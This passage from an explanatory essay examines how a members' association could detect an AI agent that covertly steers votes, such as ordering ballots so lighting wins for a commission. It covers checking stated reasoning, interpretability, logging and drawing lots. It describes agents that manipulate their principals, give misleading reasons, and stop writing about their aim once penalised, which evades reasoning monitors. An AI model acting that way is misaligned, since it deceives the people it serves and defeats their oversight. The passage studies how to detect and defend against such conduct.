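Checking how members can revoke an agent's authority shows how long covert control could last and how much damage it could do, but not whether it has happened. Members will dismiss an agent only if they want to, and after the lighting campaign 81 of the 90 were happy with the results. Keeping the agent is therefore weak evidence that they approve of how it behaves. Some actions also can't be reversed by a vote. Once the contractor has dug up the garden to lay cables, dismissing anyone involved won't bring it back that summer.

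### The agent's stated reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may reveal an aim. If the agent writes "lighting last, so that it wins" in its notes for one round, the members have good reason to suspect that it chose the order for its effect. They should still check this against its behaviour, because an agent writing in the voice of the late founder might boast about winning the vote for street lamps while using the same template it has always used.

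Innocent notes are much weaker evidence. If training produced a habit of putting lighting last, the agent may have no reasoning about lamps to write down. It may also write down a reason that had little to do with the choice, which is sometimes easy to spot. Suppose the agent says it used alphabetical order but matched the playground against the garden first. Alphabetical order would have matched the garden against lighting. If the agent cites custom one month and simplicity the next, and lighting comes last both times, neither reason explains the order.

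Training on the notes can make covert control harder to detect. If a developer penalises any mention of the commission, the agent may keep ordering the votes to earn it but stop writing about it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning it had become harder to tell what a model was doing from its written reasoning.

Researchers can also examine the activity inside a model. Carroll and colleagues mention game-playing agents whose internal activity corresponded to important facts about the game, such as the status of a flag they were trying to capture. Researchers might search the association's agent for activity that tracks the commission. Finding it would show that the agent represents the commission, but not that this representation affects the order of votes. To show that, they would have to change the activity and see whether the order changed too.

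### Five cases

Applying the four tests to cases from earlier sections shows how much evidence is missing. BeeMe and Truth Terminal are real, but the other three cases are invented, so their results follow from how the examples work and aren't findings about actual agents.

| Case | Replay | Substitution | Disclosure | Revocation | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeeMe operator | Weak link to the chat: many commands had little support there | Researchers tried algorithms on the log, but not with live users | Nobody tried it, though users could compare the chat with the commands | The published account describes no way for users to replace the operator | Whether the operators were overloaded or steering on purpose |
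| Approval-maximiser | Follows the members' wishes at the time | Lighting pleases 40% before the campaign and 90% after it | Nobody has told the members why it campaigned | Contented members are unlikely to use it | Whether they would still want lamps if they knew |
| Agent that orders votes | Pays for the winner | Lighting wins about 10 of 30 rounds with a random order and 27 with the agent's | Members don't know that other orders have other winners | Works if they can take over the order | Whether it has an aim, and whose |
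| Truthful reporter | Follows the vote | The deal fails without the report and passes with it | Little to reveal if it reports on every deal | A higher voting threshold would block the deal | Which deals it chose not to investigate |
| Truth Terminal | Doesn't apply, because no crowd was instructing it | Nobody has reported a trial without its creator's selection of drafts | Its creator says that he selects, but the effect on traders is unclear | Traders could sell their tokens but had no vote on the bot | How far his selection shaped the posts, and whether later posts depended on the price |

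The members can't treat a difference under substitution as proof of wrongdoing, because an honest agent's reports, like those of the truthful reporter, also change the result.

Better records might have shown whether the BeeMe operators were following the crowd or covertly steering. If the platform had logged which messages were on an operator's screen and asked for a two-word reason with each command, researchers could at least have separated the suggestions an operator missed from those they passed over. But typing the reasons would have slowed down operators who were already rushed.

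### Making the answers easier to get

An association can organize itself in ways that make these tests easier to run. Each change takes some work or money, so a group that spends a few hundred a year on benches may reasonably skip most of them.

If one agent writes the summaries and a separate system counts the votes, the members can replace that agent for a month without changing how votes are counted. A few lines of ordinary code can count votes, but they can't interpret a message like "lamps would be nice if there's money left after the garden". The members must either tick boxes, which can't express such conditions, or let a second agent interpret their messages, which gives that agent discretion too. If both agents use the same model, they may have the same tendencies.

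Drawing the order by lot removes the agent's control over it, but in a cycle it leaves the choice between a garden and lamps to luck, which some members will find absurd. A fixed order is also sometimes useful, for instance when people need to settle the drainage before they can sensibly vote on a garden. The members could compromise by drawing lots in 10 rounds out of 30, picked at random, and letting the agent set the order in the other 20. If lighting wins 3 of the 10 and 18 of the 20, they can compare results with and without the agent's ordering without running a separate experiment, though the agent will already have influenced the results of the 20 rounds. Drawing lots also doesn't stop an agent from splitting the garden vote among three kinds of garden.

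A useful published log would include every question, summary and private message, the order of votes, the agent's stated reasons, and what the developer stood to earn. Carroll and colleagues cite a warning that companies that personalise their advertising produce so many versions that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later. Even the association's agent, if it writes to 90 members every week, produces 4,680 messages a year that somebody has to read.

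Logs also threaten privacy. In a group of 90, deleting a name won't hide the parent who asked for a wheelchair-accessible path. If the log shows everyone's rankings before the vote, anyone can work out which order would suit them. The members could publish the agent's messages immediately and give the rankings only to an auditor, but then they have to trust the auditor.

A week between the vote and the payment gives members time to run a test or raise an objection while the decision is still easy to reverse. During that week, however, the quote may expire, and a hazard such as an icy path remains untreated. Members could exempt urgent repairs, provided someone other than the agent decides what is urgent.

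*Getting a copy to test.* Replay and the 30 invented rankings both require access to the agent, which its developer may refuse. Carroll and colleagues note that when Twitter published parts of its recommendation algorithm, it left out the trained models that an audit would most need. The association could require a test copy in the contract, though this may raise the price or leave fewer suppliers to choose from. It should also keep some of its test rankings secret, so that the developer can't train the agent to pass them.
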